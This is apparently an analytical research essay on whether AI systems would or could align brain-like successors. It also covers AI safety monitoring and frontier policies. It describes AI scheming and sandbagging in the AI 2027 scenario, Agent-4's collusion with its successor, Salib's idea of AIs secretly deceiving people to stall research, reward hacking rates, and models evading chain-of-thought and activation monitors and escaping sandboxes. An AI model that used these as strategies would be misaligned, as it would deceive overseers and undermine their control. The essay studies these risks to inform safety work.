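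He takes some comfort that flattery and cheating by AI also spoil capability research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve these problems. But Chen and colleagues expect alignment to fall behind as the failures get harder. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. A failure that appears only after days of independent work takes days to test, and testing a system that never stops learning could take even longer.

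### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes thinks that getting AI to help with alignment research is "pretty doomed". One of his reasons is that the plan is circular, because an AI that isn't yet aligned doesn't care whether it solves the problem. At best it wants to impress people, and people are often impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. His evidence is that experts keep disagreeing about which plans would work, so some of them must believe in plans that wouldn't.

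*Reward button alignment* considers an AI that wants people to press a button. The paper argues that a learner could come to want this quite easily, because a button press is much more definite than helpfulness. But if people asked such an AI for an alignment plan, it would try to produce whatever got the button pressed, and the plan would only need to convince them. Giving the AI a longer-term goal could be worse, because an AI that wanted people to be pleased with its plan in the long run would have a motive to take control of them.

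This objection is weaker for a language model, which by Byrnes's own account gets most of its motives from human text. It might try to solve the problem for the reasons a decent scientist would. The evidence on how current models behave is mixed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' attempts, and in two-thirds of those cases the agent reran a method hoping for a lucky score. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Models seem much more likely to cheat when they can't succeed otherwise, and aligning an unfamiliar learner may be closer to the impossible tasks than to the ten failures.

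Byrnes also objects on timing, because he expects that by the time an AI of the new kind can contribute to alignment research, it could easily finish building superintelligence. That would take only some further experiments and putting pieces together, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work and foresight about new problems. In the formula, C would be close to zero. If finishing superintelligence takes one more researcher-year and alignment takes 30, the developer needs 97% of its researchers on alignment even when k is 1.

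This objection applies to help from the new kind of AI. He favours getting help from language models where possible, though he doesn't expect them to become much more than useful tools. Their main advantage as alignment researchers is that they can start while C is still large, but they would have no learner to experiment on. C drops sharply once they discover the learning method, so most of the work on reward functions would have to come before then. A developer that wanted to keep the balance would therefore assign its agents to reward functions first and delay the search for a better learning method.

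How much language models could help with alignment also depends on how they find the new method. If they work out how the cortex learns, the same ability should help them understand how the brain's reward function produces kindness. But they might find the method by testing many thousands of programs on a good metric, which takes much less understanding. They could then make the successor possible without being good at the conceptual work needed to align it.

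Results so far suggest the second possibility is more likely. Agents do very well when they have a score to improve. In the two case studies by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, which had no such score, the agents did the engineering well but gave up on good ideas too early. That could change as models improve, but a developer would need to see it change before relying on the predecessor for alignment.

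### An experiment with an unfamiliar learner

Researchers could test this on a small scale by asking agents to align a learner that isn't a language model. The researchers would build a learner with a world model, a planner and a value function, and start it from random weights in a simulated workshop shared with other characters. The details of its learning rule would be new and unpublished, so the agents couldn't rely on the literature. The agents would get the code and a fixed budget, and could design the reward function, the learner's early experience and any safeguards. They could run trials and see how often the learner showed a few known failures, such as stealing parts from other characters.

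Before the experiment, a separate group would write a list of other failures and keep it secret. The list might include hiding damage from the supervisor, blocking the off switch, altering the reward record, and losing good habits after long experience. The agents would submit one final design. The researchers would run it for ten times as long as any of the agents' trials, with more computing power for planning, and count the failures that were on the secret list.

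The agents would also have to state in advance how likely the learner was to pass. A standard way to score such a forecast is

penalty = (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the learner fails, an agent that gave it a 95% chance receives a penalty of 0.90, while one that said 50% receives 0.25. This would measure the danger that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, a reassuring safety assessment that turns out to be wrong.

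The same agents should also try to align a small language model that has its own list of hidden failures. If they did much better with that model, the difference would show how much they depend on a familiar subject. Human teams given the same number of scored attempts would provide the fair comparison that the August study lacks.

The researchers could estimate k by also asking both the agents and the human teams to reduce how much experience the learner needs. If the agents were 20 times faster than people at this second task but only four times faster at alignment, k would be 5 relative to human researchers.

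A small learner in a workshop can't deceive people the way a superintelligence could, and its hidden failures would be ones that somebody had thought of. If agents aligned it, that would be only modest evidence that they could align the real successor. Developers would learn more if the agents failed, especially if they had been confident, because the real task would be harder and nobody would have a list of the failures to check for.

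## Whether the older system would want to align the newer one with people

A predecessor that could align its successor might not want to align it with people. If it learns how to write a reward function that reliably produces a chosen motive, it can use that knowledge for any motive. An able predecessor with bad aims would therefore be more dangerous than an incompetent one. ("Want" here is shorthand for the results a system tends to bring about, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.)

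Whether the older system would want to align the newer one with people matters more as people delegate more of the work. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research is the last alignment work people do. After that, the outcome depends on that AI's goals.

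### Three predecessors and one discovery

Suppose a language-model agent checks the results of overnight experiments and finds a small learner that masters new games from a hundredth of the usual experience and keeps getting better. No person has seen the result yet. The agent could report the learner, build a larger version, delay it, or shape it to serve the agent's own goals.

An agent that shares people's aims would probably report the learner and its own worries about it, and ask people to work on the reward function before making the learner bigger. But if it expected the company to rush ahead, or the secret to leak, it might conclude that people would be better off not knowing. It would then be acting on people's behalf while taking the decision away from them. It might also struggle to consult them properly. Conitzer compares asking people about the plans of a far more capable AI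 to asking a dog, which has useful views about dinner, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

An agent that follows instructions without sharing the aims behind them reports the result if reporting is part of its job, and builds the larger version when someone tells it to. It doesn't delay anything on its own initiative. It works on how the successor should treat people if its instructions describe this in detail, but not if they only mention beating a benchmark. This makes it the easiest of the three to predict. But a great deal depends on what its instructions leave out and on who gives them, since it would serve a thief who had stolen its weights just as well.

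An agent with aims of its own would want to know how the new learner would affect them. It has a reason to build the learner if it can make the learner serve those aims, and a reason to delay if it can't. It may well report the discovery in either case, since a valuable result earns trust and computing power, and another agent would probably find the same thing soon. So a prompt and honest report is weak evidence about whether the agent has aims of its own.

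### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an AI with its own aims would usually put off creating a smarter AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the standard case for worrying about AI, which is that a capable system can have almost any goal, most goals make power and survival useful, and alignment is hard. If this gives people reason to fear an AI smarter than they are, he argues, it gives an AI the same reason to fear one smarter than itself.

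An AI's successor could conflict with it even if the AI copied its goal into the new system, which people can't do. Salib's example is an AI that its makers trained to produce paper clips. If the scoring rule counts only the clips each system makes itself, a successor with the same rule competes with the first AI for steel. If the rule counts everyone's clips, the two can still want different things, because what a system learns to value can differ from what its training rewarded. Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal and came to value bending, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher, but to an AI that cares about bending it is a disaster.

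Researchers have seen AI systems learn goals their designers didn't intend. Salib describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. To pass on its real goals, an AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which it can't read any better than people can.

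The AI's next step depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving on itself, and aligning the result. Salib expects them in that order, since improving an AI on purpose seems to require most of the understanding needed to see the danger, and there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Nearly everyone can understand a film about dangerous AI, a few people can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore pause self-improvement until it had solved alignment for itself. If the decision were up to the AIs, progress would level off for a while, and people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

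Salib's claim that AIs have no real advantage in aligning their successors seems too strong when one language model builds another. The older model could start the new one from its own weights, and traits pass fairly easily between models that share their starting weights. Neither advantage applies to a brain-like successor, so his argument is strongest there. A language model with its own aims should therefore be more willing to help build the next language model than a brain-like system. Its developers would see rapid progress on the language model and disappointing progress on the brain-like system, but they would see the same pattern if the brain-like system were simply harder to build.

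### Why it might go ahead anyway

Competition is one reason. Say the AI cares only about whether the eventual successor shares its aims. Let p be the chance of that if it builds the successor now, p′ the chance if it does more research first, and r the chance that a rival builds one, or that people replace the AI, in the meantime. It does better to build now if

p > (1 − r)p′

With p at 20% and p′ at 80%, waiting is better unless r is above 75%. That would be an unusually tight race, though not an absurd one if rival companies are only months behind. An AI content with things as they are would have more to lose by building, so it would wait longer.

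Salib thinks AIs might escape this trap more easily than people do. They could show one another their code, or predict one another because they are copies, and at first there may be only a few of them. Escape would also be easier if AI development is a stag hunt, as Salib suspects, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, going ahead is best only if the other side will too, so believable promises are enough to stop everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer found that some attendees described the choice to start self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, while others said that was wrong.

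Even a perfect agreement among AIs would not bind the companies that own them. A developer whose model refuses to work on a new design can retrain it or use another model. Salib answers that the AIs might secretly hold back human research as well. That could stop a dangerous successor, but it would require AI systems to deceive the people in charge of them, which most safety researchers would consider the start of a catastrophe. The deception would also have to go undetected by monitoring for as long as the pause lasted.

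Many systems might also not care. Salib's argument requires an AI that cares what happens after its own work is done. A model whose goal is to finish its current task or get a high score today loses nothing if a successor later uses the world for something else. Salib thinks an AI's goals will tend to refer to the AI itself, since training rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. But "do well on my task" refers to the system too, and that goal ends when the task does. There is also a selection effect, because if the models in nine out of ten AI projects hold back from building a successor, the successor will come from the tenth.

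### A successor loyal to its predecessor

The other reason to go ahead is that the AI might learn to align a successor to its own goals, which is when Salib's pause would end. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the more common view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, and that people may not like the improvements.

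*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. OpenBrain wants every generation to follow a document called the Spec. Agent-3 does what looks good to its managers, though it isn't hostile. It makes a half-serious attempt to align its successor, Agent-4, to the Spec and fails for the same reasons as the human staff. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people making decisions won't give up much performance for safety.

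Agent-4 has aims of its own. It likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats the Spec as a chief executive might treat tiresome regulations. It deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its replacement, and on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or actually work. When the company's monitors add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed version had been trying to do them badly. An oversight committee finds the evidence inconclusive and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

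Agent-4 then has the problem Salib describes. It knows little about how goals form in an AI, and it has a jumble of drives and can't clearly tell which are its real goals. But its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, which amounts to the labour of about 18 million researchers. It puts off the philosophical question of what its real goals are and builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. The company still has Agent-4 help monitor Agent-5, and the two collude.

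In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host asks Lifland why a task that defeats people should go so smoothly for an AI. Lifland mainly credits effort, guessing that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as the human researchers did. Passing on a goal that training has already produced once may also be easier than instilling a different one. He acknowledges how uncertain this is. The team had no model of alignment comparable to its capability forecasts, and he thinks the misalignment in the story largely reflects what its members already expected.

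He also mentions the idea that an AI could change itself gradually and check at every step that its goals were intact, though he isn't sure it would apply to Agent-4. Salib had already responded to a version of this idea when he posted his argument online, saying that an AI whose values had drifted would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't go back. The AI would have to foresee the drift, which probably requires being able to read its own weights. With a brain-like successor, there may be no gradual path to check, because it starts from random weights.

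The change of design in *AI 2027* only partly resembles the one discussed here. The scenario calls Agent-5 arguably a completely new paradigm, and AI researchers find it after narrowing the gap with human learning. (In the scenario, Agent-4 still uses about 4,000 times as much computing as a brain for the same learning.) But Agent-5 comes out of Agent-4's study of its own circuits. Agent-4 untangles them and rewrites much of the network as readable code, so there is a place in the new design to put its goals. With a brain-like successor, Agent-4 could understand all its own weights and still not know what reward function to write. If it used its own approval as the reward, the successor might learn to fool Agent-4, just as it might learn to fool people.

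The story makes it plausible that an AI could pass its aims to a redesigned version of itself. It gives much less support to the idea that a language model could pass them to a different kind of learner. Eighteen million researchers might manage that too, but then people would be relying on the difficulty of a problem they had set the same AI to work on. Methods that would let a good predecessor make its successor care about people would also let a bad one end Salib's pause.

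An AI that can't align its successor may still be dangerous. Lifland generally thinks a misaligned AI does better by staying inside its company, where the computing power and influence are. He thinks the best argument for trying to escape applies to an AI that expects to be replaced and can't align its replacement, because it would lose even if it stayed.

### When the predecessor insists on proof

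Before language models, some researchers asked a simpler version of the question, which was whether an agent that acts only on what it can prove could approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined this in "Vingean Reflection", a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, announced in *New report* (2015). The paper is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. An agent therefore has to trust its successor's reasoning without knowing the conclusions in advance.

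Call the agent A and the successor B. Both use the same formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. Each takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. B is faster and will find proofs that A never would. Write □φ for "T proves φ". A would like to argue as follows:

1. If B takes action b, then □safe(b), because B acts only on proofs.
2. If □safe(b), then safe(b), because what T proves is true.
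3. Therefore whatever B does is safe.

The problem is in line 2. A believes that if T proves φ, then φ is true, but A acts only on proofs in T, so T itself has to prove this (□φ → φ). Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. A would therefore have to prove in advance that each of B's possible actions was safe, which would leave little reason to build B.

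The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves what ψ says, namely □ψ → φ. T can also check its own proofs, so it proves □ψ. Putting these together, it proves φ. This shows that □ψ → □φ, and T can follow the argument itself.
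2. By assumption □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But that is exactly what ψ says, so T has proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it also proves □ψ, and by line 2 it proves φ.

Let φ be "0 = 1". If a consistent theory of this kind proved that it never proves 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is a contradiction. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

A can use T to justify trusting a weaker theory, so it could approve a successor with fewer axioms. That successor could approve one with fewer still. An agent that starts three levels up allows three handoffs, and the last agent can't approve a successor this way. Each successor therefore reasons from a weaker theory than the one before, even though the systems should be getting better.

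*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as part of the broader problem of getting a successor to robustly pursue the first agent's goals while learning things the first agent doesn't know. It describes no deep difference between this problem and keeping one's own goals stable over time, which agrees with Salib's reply about gradual change. It also notes that the first agent may not fully understand its own goals, as was true of Agent-4.

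Löb's theorem wouldn't stop a real developer, because none could get as far as line 1. Nobody has a formal definition of what is safe for people, or a formal theory of the world in which to prove that an action meets it. Language models don't restrict themselves to actions they have proven safe, and a brain-like learner wouldn't either. The theorem also rules out only a particular kind of certainty. Mathematicians routinely use axioms whose consistency they can't prove from those axioms. A predecessor could judge a new design as an engineer judges a bridge, from partial theory, tests and a margin for error.

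Each approval of a successor carries some risk. If each handoff independently has a 99% chance of preserving the original aims, the chance that they survive 20 handoffs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per handoff, it is about 36%. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) reaches a related result in a formal model. An agent that optimises imperfectly can lose alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, but one that merely lacks knowledge does not. A single jump to a new paradigm requires fewer approvals than a long series of upgrades, but that one approval is much less likely to be right.

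### How current models behave when they work on other models

Conitzer ran a simple test as an ordinary user. He asked an AI model to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without further instructions. It did the whole job, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried all kinds of changes with what looked like enthusiasm and apparently some success. The new model was poor because the AI had little computing power.

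A toy model poses no threat to the system that trains it, so it doesn't test the reluctance one might expect from Salib's argument. In a study closer to the real case, Claude Sonnet 5 did a good part of the work of aligning an early Claude Opus 4.8. Agents in that study occasionally cheated, mostly by repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score, but they seem to have wanted a higher score rather than any particular values for the next model.

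This is mildly encouraging, but all three kinds of predecessor would do such work well under observation. Suppose an agent that shares people's aims behaves properly in 99% of routine tests, and one that secretly pursues its own aims does so in 98%. If an agent behaves properly in a hundred of these tests, the odds that it shares people's aims are multiplied by (0.99/0.98)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8. If researchers could find situations in which the second kind of agent misbehaved half the time, good behaviour in two tests would multiply the odds by about 3.9.

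*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes questions that directly test whether a model would align its successor with people. Each question describes a scenario and offers an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, drawn from *AI 2027*, the misaligned option is to align the successor with the model's own values while making it appear to evaluators to follow the official specification. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, working from well-known texts on AI safety. Such questions can detect a model that openly favours its own values, but they are less useful against one that can guess which answer the evaluators want.

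The paper's subtitle claims that discussion of AI can cause "self-fulfilling" alignment or misalignment. If that is right, a language model's attitude to its successor depends partly on the stories in its training data. Those stories include *AI 2027*, which remarks that science-fiction tropes seem to find their way into real AI behaviour. Developers could then influence the older model's motives fairly cheaply by changing the text it learns from. But a model's answers may also shift over a long job. Conitzer mentions that reasoning models have recently begun to "self-jailbreak", or reason their way out of following their safety training, and he doubts that researchers clearly foresaw this and other recent failures.

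To separate motive from competence, developers could ask a model to train another towards a specification that differs harmlessly from the trainer's own values, such as preferring blunt criticism to gentle criticism. A trainer with a stake in the outcome would tend to err towards its own values, while one that was merely incompetent would err in no particular direction. The two models would need to be unrelated, to rule out subliminal learning. Developers could also give several models the same assignment and check whether each one's errors lean towards its own preferences.

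## Safety plans and rules that assume the same kind of system

To avoid relying on a model's motives alone, developers monitor what it does, test it before release and limit what it can access. Governments have also passed laws covering the models that took the most computing to train. Most of these safeguards were developed for language models. Some would work on any dangerous software, but others depend on features that a brain-like successor might lack, such as reasoning written in words or fixed weights.

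### Reading the model's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a hard question. This text, called the chain of thought, serves as working memory. People can mostly read it because the model learned to write from human text. A second model can therefore check it for signs of a plan to cheat or escape.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this check had become less reliable for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure whether a model could alter its reasoning on instruction. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. A model that can alter its reasoning on instruction can also leave things out. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor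 was reading, it sometimes wrote far less reasoning, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Astra also set off about half as many serious alarms as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, but the number would also halve if its behaviour stayed the same and the monitor caught 40% of cases instead of 80%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, released in November, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. So the safeguard is weakening even without a move to a new kind of system.

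A brain-like successor might not write down its reasoning. It would plan using its world model and planner, and, like people, it could work out a complicated scheme without putting any of it into words. Developers could instead record the options the planner considered and the value it gave to each. These records would be better than a chain of thought in one respect, because they would come from the process that makes the decision. But the options would be patterns in a world model that the system had built for itself, so someone would have to translate them.

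### Looking inside the network

OpenAI has started to monitor its models' internal signals as well. A simple version of such a monitor, called an activation classifier, raises an alarm when

w · h > c

where h is the list of signals at one point in the network, w is a direction that researchers found by comparing examples of good and bad behaviour, and c is a cut-off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs classifiers on every token a model writes and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

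The idea should carry over to a brain-like system, since any neural network has signals to record. Neuroscientists fit similar decoders to recordings from living brains. The classifiers themselves would not carry over, because each w fits one network. If the network keeps learning, w also goes out of date. Suppose that deception adds a signal of strength m in some direction, and that w has length one. The classifier then registers

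m cos θ

where θ is the angle between that direction and w. If further learning turns the direction by 60°, the classifier registers half as much as before, and an alarm set to go off at 60% of the original signal stays silent.

Researchers could refit the classifiers regularly. But they would need fresh examples of deception each time, and if the learner had found a new way to deceive, they wouldn't know which examples to label.

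Speed is also a problem. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. In that time, a system that learns 100 times as fast as a person, the low end of Byrnes's estimate, would learn as much as a person does in two days. Developers could stop the learning automatically at the first alarm and let people investigate afterwards. That seems well worth doing, although if false alarms were frequent, someone would soon want to disable the automatic stop.

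### Testing a system that keeps changing

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release. These tests are informative because every user gets the same weights that the testers had. Some developers also want to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. With a continual learner, both the system and the context can change the week after someone signs the argument. Byrnes adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss abilities the system hasn't figured out yet.

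One remedy is to test again after a set amount of learning. OpenAI's first safety framework worked roughly like this. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to repeat its tests at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. For a fast learner, tests spaced this way would be too far apart. If a system grew from nothing to the level of a 20-year-old in two weeks and was tested on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would be at the equivalent of age 11 in the fourth test and 23 in the fifth.

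Developers could instead freeze the weights between updates. The released version would store its experience without learning from it, and the developer would train a new version on that experience and test it before releasing it. This would restore most of the value of testing, but it would give up much of what makes the new system useful, because the system couldn't get better at a customer's work until the next release.

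Developers who let every copy learn separately have to test many of them. If 1% of copies have picked up a dangerous habit and the test always detects it, testing 100 copies at random would find at least one bad copy 63% of the time, and testing 300 would find one 95% of the time. Testers should work on duplicates that they delete afterwards, because a system that remembers earlier tests will recognise later ones more easily. OpenAI already sees more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 Astra's weights don't change between tests.

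### Laws that count computing

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The table compares these thresholds with the two estimates of what a human-level brain-like system would need, Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² operations and a commenter's of 3 × 10²³.

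| Law | Threshold | Compared with Byrnes's guess | Compared with the commenter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 500 times higher | 33 times higher |
| California's act | 10²⁶ | 5,000 times higher | 330 times higher |

Neither law would automatically cover such a system. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows the model exists.

Continual learning makes it unclear how to count training operations. If a system used 2 × 10²² operations in two weeks of initial training and then kept learning at the same rate, it would pass the European threshold after about 19 years. A thousand copies that pooled what they learned would together pass it in a week, though whether they would count as one model is a legal question.

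Company policies can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with both laws, uses their definitions of a covered model. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A system that became superintelligent during testing, as Byrnes expects, might fall outside the framework.

Compute thresholds are still worth keeping. Regulators can check them before anyone knows what a model can do, and if Greenblatt is right that the first versions will need very large clusters, they would exceed both thresholds. The thresholds fail if the method needs little compute from the start, so regulators need something else for that case.

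Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a different measure, which OpenAI has adopted as the most promising basis for shared limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the penalty used in pretraining, averaged over text the model hasn't seen. On OpenAI's main data set, this logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and a model at 0.70 would give it 50%. He wants developers to agree not to go below a set level until they have better ways to monitor their models, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

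Measuring perplexity would catch a language model trained with too little compute to cross a compute threshold. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, calls perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason. But it would miss a brain-like learner, which could be excellent at running a company and poor at guessing the next word of a web page. Even for language models, perplexity leaves a lot out. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Pachocki includes this in his own list of the metric's weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces.

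OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says that shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches" and that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations. Those evaluations could include how much experience a system needs to learn unfamiliar tasks, which a search for a continual learner would also measure. This measure works for any design. A system could deliberately learn slowly to stay below a limit based on it, but a small early learner is unlikely to do so.

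### Whether a small experiment would trigger the plans

Suppose again that an agent's overnight experiment produces a small learner that masters new games from a hundredth of the usual experience. It can't do anything dangerous yet. The three leading developers' plans would treat it differently, but probably none would require anyone to stop.

Google DeepMind is the most open about its assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) assumes that frontier AI will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, and that abilities will grow roughly continuously with computing and research effort, without large jumps. The new learner could violate both assumptions. Because they are in writing, staff can tell when the plan no longer applies, but the company needs to give someone the job of checking and the authority to act on the answer.

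Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, set a threshold for accelerated AI research at two years' worth of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which it estimated had grown an average of 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

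A method that needs a thousandth of the usual compute would reach that threshold if it worked at full scale. The policy counted projected growth as well as observed growth, so a worried researcher could have invoked it right away. But the projection would rest on one toy system that plays games. Effective compute also compares methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance, and it isn't clear what measure of performance would apply to both a game-playing learner and a language model.

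OpenAI's rules have changed the most. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives more details. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

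Hardly any of this plan depends on the system's design, so it is the most useful of the three for a successor. A dissenting report would be as valuable for a brain-like learner as for a transformer. The monitoring is weaker, because the monitors in the guidelines are meant to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a new kind of learner may misbehave in new ways. The bigger difficulty is that an overnight run on a few GPUs isn't a frontier run, so the safety case would come only when someone proposed a large follow-up. If the method needs little computing, that may never happen.

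OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on compute thresholds, and it requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical level of capability. In the 2025 text, a model reaches that level in AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A single discovery would not meet the second condition until the faster pace had lasted that long. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August that the company was replacing the document, so these rules may change.

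In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the next level down, High. The tests behind that rating include training a small language model faster and finding the cause of a failed experiment. They measure how good the predecessor is at research. That skill is a good reason for more care in general, but the tests don't detect what the predecessor discovers.

OpenAI's monitors might well cover the log of the overnight experiment, since they cover internal use of its models with tools. But they screen for theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, not for good research results. The most relevant protection may be containment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. If the agent's experiments run inside the same sandbox, the small learner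 is contained too, whatever its design. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone, because its agents escaped one in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A developer could require a review before anyone enlarges a learner that reaches a fixed level of performance on unfamiliar tasks with less than a tenth of the experience the best known method needs. If agents run 100,000 small experiments and 1% look that good by luck, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms, perhaps for a single real discovery. Requiring three independent successes, each on new tasks, would cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.1, though a real discovery that passes each test 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time. Leaks and scoring errors would repeat from one test to the next, so the actual number of false alarms would be higher, but probably still low enough for people to check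 each one.

### What to do with the discovery

If the review confirms the result, the developer has to decide whether to publish the method, keep it secret, pause, or test it in small steps. Some of these can be combined, but publication can't be undone.

Publishing the algorithm would let outside researchers work on the safety of the new system while it was still weak, and would make it harder for one company to gain overwhelming power. It would do little harm if rivals were about to find the same method anyway. The argument against publishing is strongest if training is cheap. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. The developer could publish a warning and some safety results without the algorithm, but competitors would still learn that a better method exists and roughly where to look for it.

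Secrecy preserves the developer's lead, and the developer can use that time for testing. Byrnes expects even a developer with a large lead to gain months at best. Secrecy also hides the safety work from most of the people who could find faults in it.

A learning method is also harder to protect than a model. Stealing a model requires copying an enormous file, but an employee could explain the main idea of a new algorithm in one conversation. If each person who knows the idea has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given month, there is a 30% chance that 50 people will keep it secret for a year. With ten people the chance is 79%, but ten people can't do much safety research unless they rely on the predecessor for most of it.

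A pause would give alignment research time to catch up before the new system became capable. Developers could stop only enlarging the learner and keep working on its reward function. The objection is that rivals wouldn't stop. OpenAI says that its September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It therefore wants shared standards. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. But to get rivals to pause over a specific discovery, a developer would have to tell them something about it.

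Testing in small steps is the only one of the four that produces evidence about the new system. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked its models' behaviour and its safeguards in smaller ones. If the full system needs R times as much computing as the first toy, and each step multiplies the computing by f, the number of steps is

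log R / log f

If R is 1,000, scaling up by doubling takes ten steps, and two weeks of testing after each would take 20 weeks. A developer with a three-month lead would have time for six steps, so each would have to be about three times as large as the last.

One of those steps might be dangerously large. If a single run could go all the way to superintelligence, which Byrnes doesn't rule out, the tests between runs would all come too early or too late. Developers could reduce this risk by also stopping for tests within each run. They would learn from the experiments how to make the system stronger as well as how to make it safe, and so would anyone who stole the results.

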